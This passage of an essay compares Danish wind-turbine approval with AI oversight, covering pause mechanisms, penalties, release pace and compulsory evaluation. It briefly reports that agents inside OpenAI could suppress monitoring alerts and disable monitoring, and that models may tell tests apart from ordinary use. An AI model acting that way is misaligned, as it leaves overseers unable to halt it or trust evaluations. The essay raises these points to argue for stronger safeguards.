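The blade-tip brake worked without electricity or a decision by the owner. Pausing or rolling back an AI model usually depends on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to act. Developers also have monitors that halt an agent automatically. These are more like the brake, but the agent may be able to interfere with them, whereas a turbine rotor cannot loosen the spring that is meant to stop it. Boone reports that the Californian complaint cites OpenAI's finding, from October, that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

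Having a brake doesn't ensure that a company will use it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said in September that slowing down to keep models under human control would be worth it. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide, so it may be uncertain who can order a pause. It also urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. The institute is not neutral, but Anthropic's change illustrates the weakness of a brake that a company can redesign for itself. A company can reasonably worry that a pause would only help less careful rivals, but that is an argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

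Such a rule works in Denmark because the authorities know where the turbines are. Each has an 18-digit number in a national register. A manufacturer that revises its service manual for safety reasons must send owners the changes free of charge within four weeks, or announce them publicly if it doesn't know who the owners are. There is no such register for copies of open-weight AI models, so no authority could order everyone who has a copy to stop using it.

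### Money that depends on approval

Risø's approval mattered to manufacturers because buyers could not get a 30% grant without it. AI has no general equivalent. The White House accord does not make any sale, subsidy or insurance policy depend on the auditor's verdict. AI products sold as medical devices need clearance from regulators, but the clearance covers the product and its stated medical use. The company that supplies the underlying model can still sell it for everything else.

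Penalties give companies some incentive, but they come after the harm and may be small. Under SB 53, they are at most $1 million per violation. In its lawsuit, California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and ordering OpenAI to surrender profits or change how it tests its models would matter much more.

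Large buyers such as governments, banks and hospitals could give developers a stronger incentive to accept independent evaluation, without a new subsidy, by buying only models that an independent evaluator had examined. Insurers could add to that incentive by charging more to cover unexamined models. The Danish grant had the advantage of applying to every buyer, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid inspection by selling to less careful buyers in Denmark.

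### Do faults appear before the next version?

Danish manufacturers introduced a new model only every two or three years, moving from 55 kilowatts to 95, 150 and 300. So they usually had time to discover faults like those in the 7.5-metre blades before designing the next size.

AI developers move much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which is two version steps in 153 days, or one about every eleven weeks. Whether this is too fast depends on the kind of fault.

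| Fault | Time until people noticed or explained it | Typical time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Buckling of the 7.5-metre blade | 9 months | 2 to 3 years |
| Fatigue at the blade root | 20 months | 2 to 3 years |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 days | About 11 weeks, at Anthropic's pace in 2026 |
| The Hugging Face attack | 7 weeks from the start of the experiment to OpenAI's August report | About 11 weeks, at the same pace |

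Obvious faults in a popular model appear within days because so many people use it. The Hugging Face attack took longer to explain, and a developer releasing models at Anthropic's pace would then have had about four weeks to change the next version. Four weeks may be enough to add a filter or monitor, but probably not to change how the company trains its models.

Slow faults are the main difficulty. Suppose a chatbot gradually makes people worse at checking its answers, and the effect becomes visible only after six months of use. At eleven weeks per version, the developer will have released two more by then, and most customers will have switched, so hardly anyone will have used the first version for six months. Researchers might still detect the harm, but they would struggle to tell which version caused it. Danish turbines stayed in place for decades, long enough for a slow-growing crack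 to appear while the same machine was still in use.

Outside evaluation can also be too slow. Apollo Research's four-month assignment is longer than the average interval between those Anthropic versions, so a report on one version could appear after its successor. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This fits the pace of releases better, provided evaluators also have a clear way to raise urgent problems between reports.

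### Would compulsory approval do more harm than good?

Compulsory approval could slow the learning it is meant to protect. If every new version needed a four-month assessment, and assessments could not overlap, a developer could release three a year instead of nearly five. Corrections would reach users later, unless the rules let developers make urgent safety fixes before assessment. A bad standard could also force every company to make the same mistake.

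Approval also tends to favour large firms, because much of its cost is the same whatever the firm's size. A $2 million assessment would be 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. Large companies might then welcome regulation as protection from competitors.

Denmark is a counterexample, because its turbine makers were small when approval began and several of them grew into world leaders under it. Heymann and Nielsen mention that the Risø engineers who managed approval also helped manufacturers with research and development. A small firm therefore got advice it could not have afforded, along with the inspection. Working so closely with manufacturers could have made the inspectors too lenient, but they still banned a method of limiting power after one accident.

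The current Danish rules also vary with turbine size. An owner who builds a single turbine with a rotor area of up to 40 square metres faces limited requirements. Turbines of up to 200 square metres, which would include Vestas's machine with its 15-metre rotor diameter, follow an international scheme for small turbines, and larger ones need fuller certification. SB 53 similarly reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a small company could train or obtain a very capable model. A threshold based on tested abilities would make more sense.

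The Danish example offers less guidance on how to inspect a model. Risø's engineers could see that a plate on the first Bonus turbine was too thin. Nobody can find dangerous behaviour by inspecting a model's weights in this way, so an approval body would depend on tests that the model may be able to distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI is right that evaluators lack common standards, but Risø also began approving turbines before it had any.

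Denmark also has a way to approve a machine before anybody fully understands it. A manufacturer can get a prototype certificate for a particular turbine at a particular place, with a written test plan. The certificate lasts at most three years and can be extended by one year. An AI developer could similarly get permission to run a new model for a few months with named customers, provided the developer reports failures and can withdraw the model. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview worked somewhat like this, except that Anthropic set the conditions itself and decided when the trial ended.
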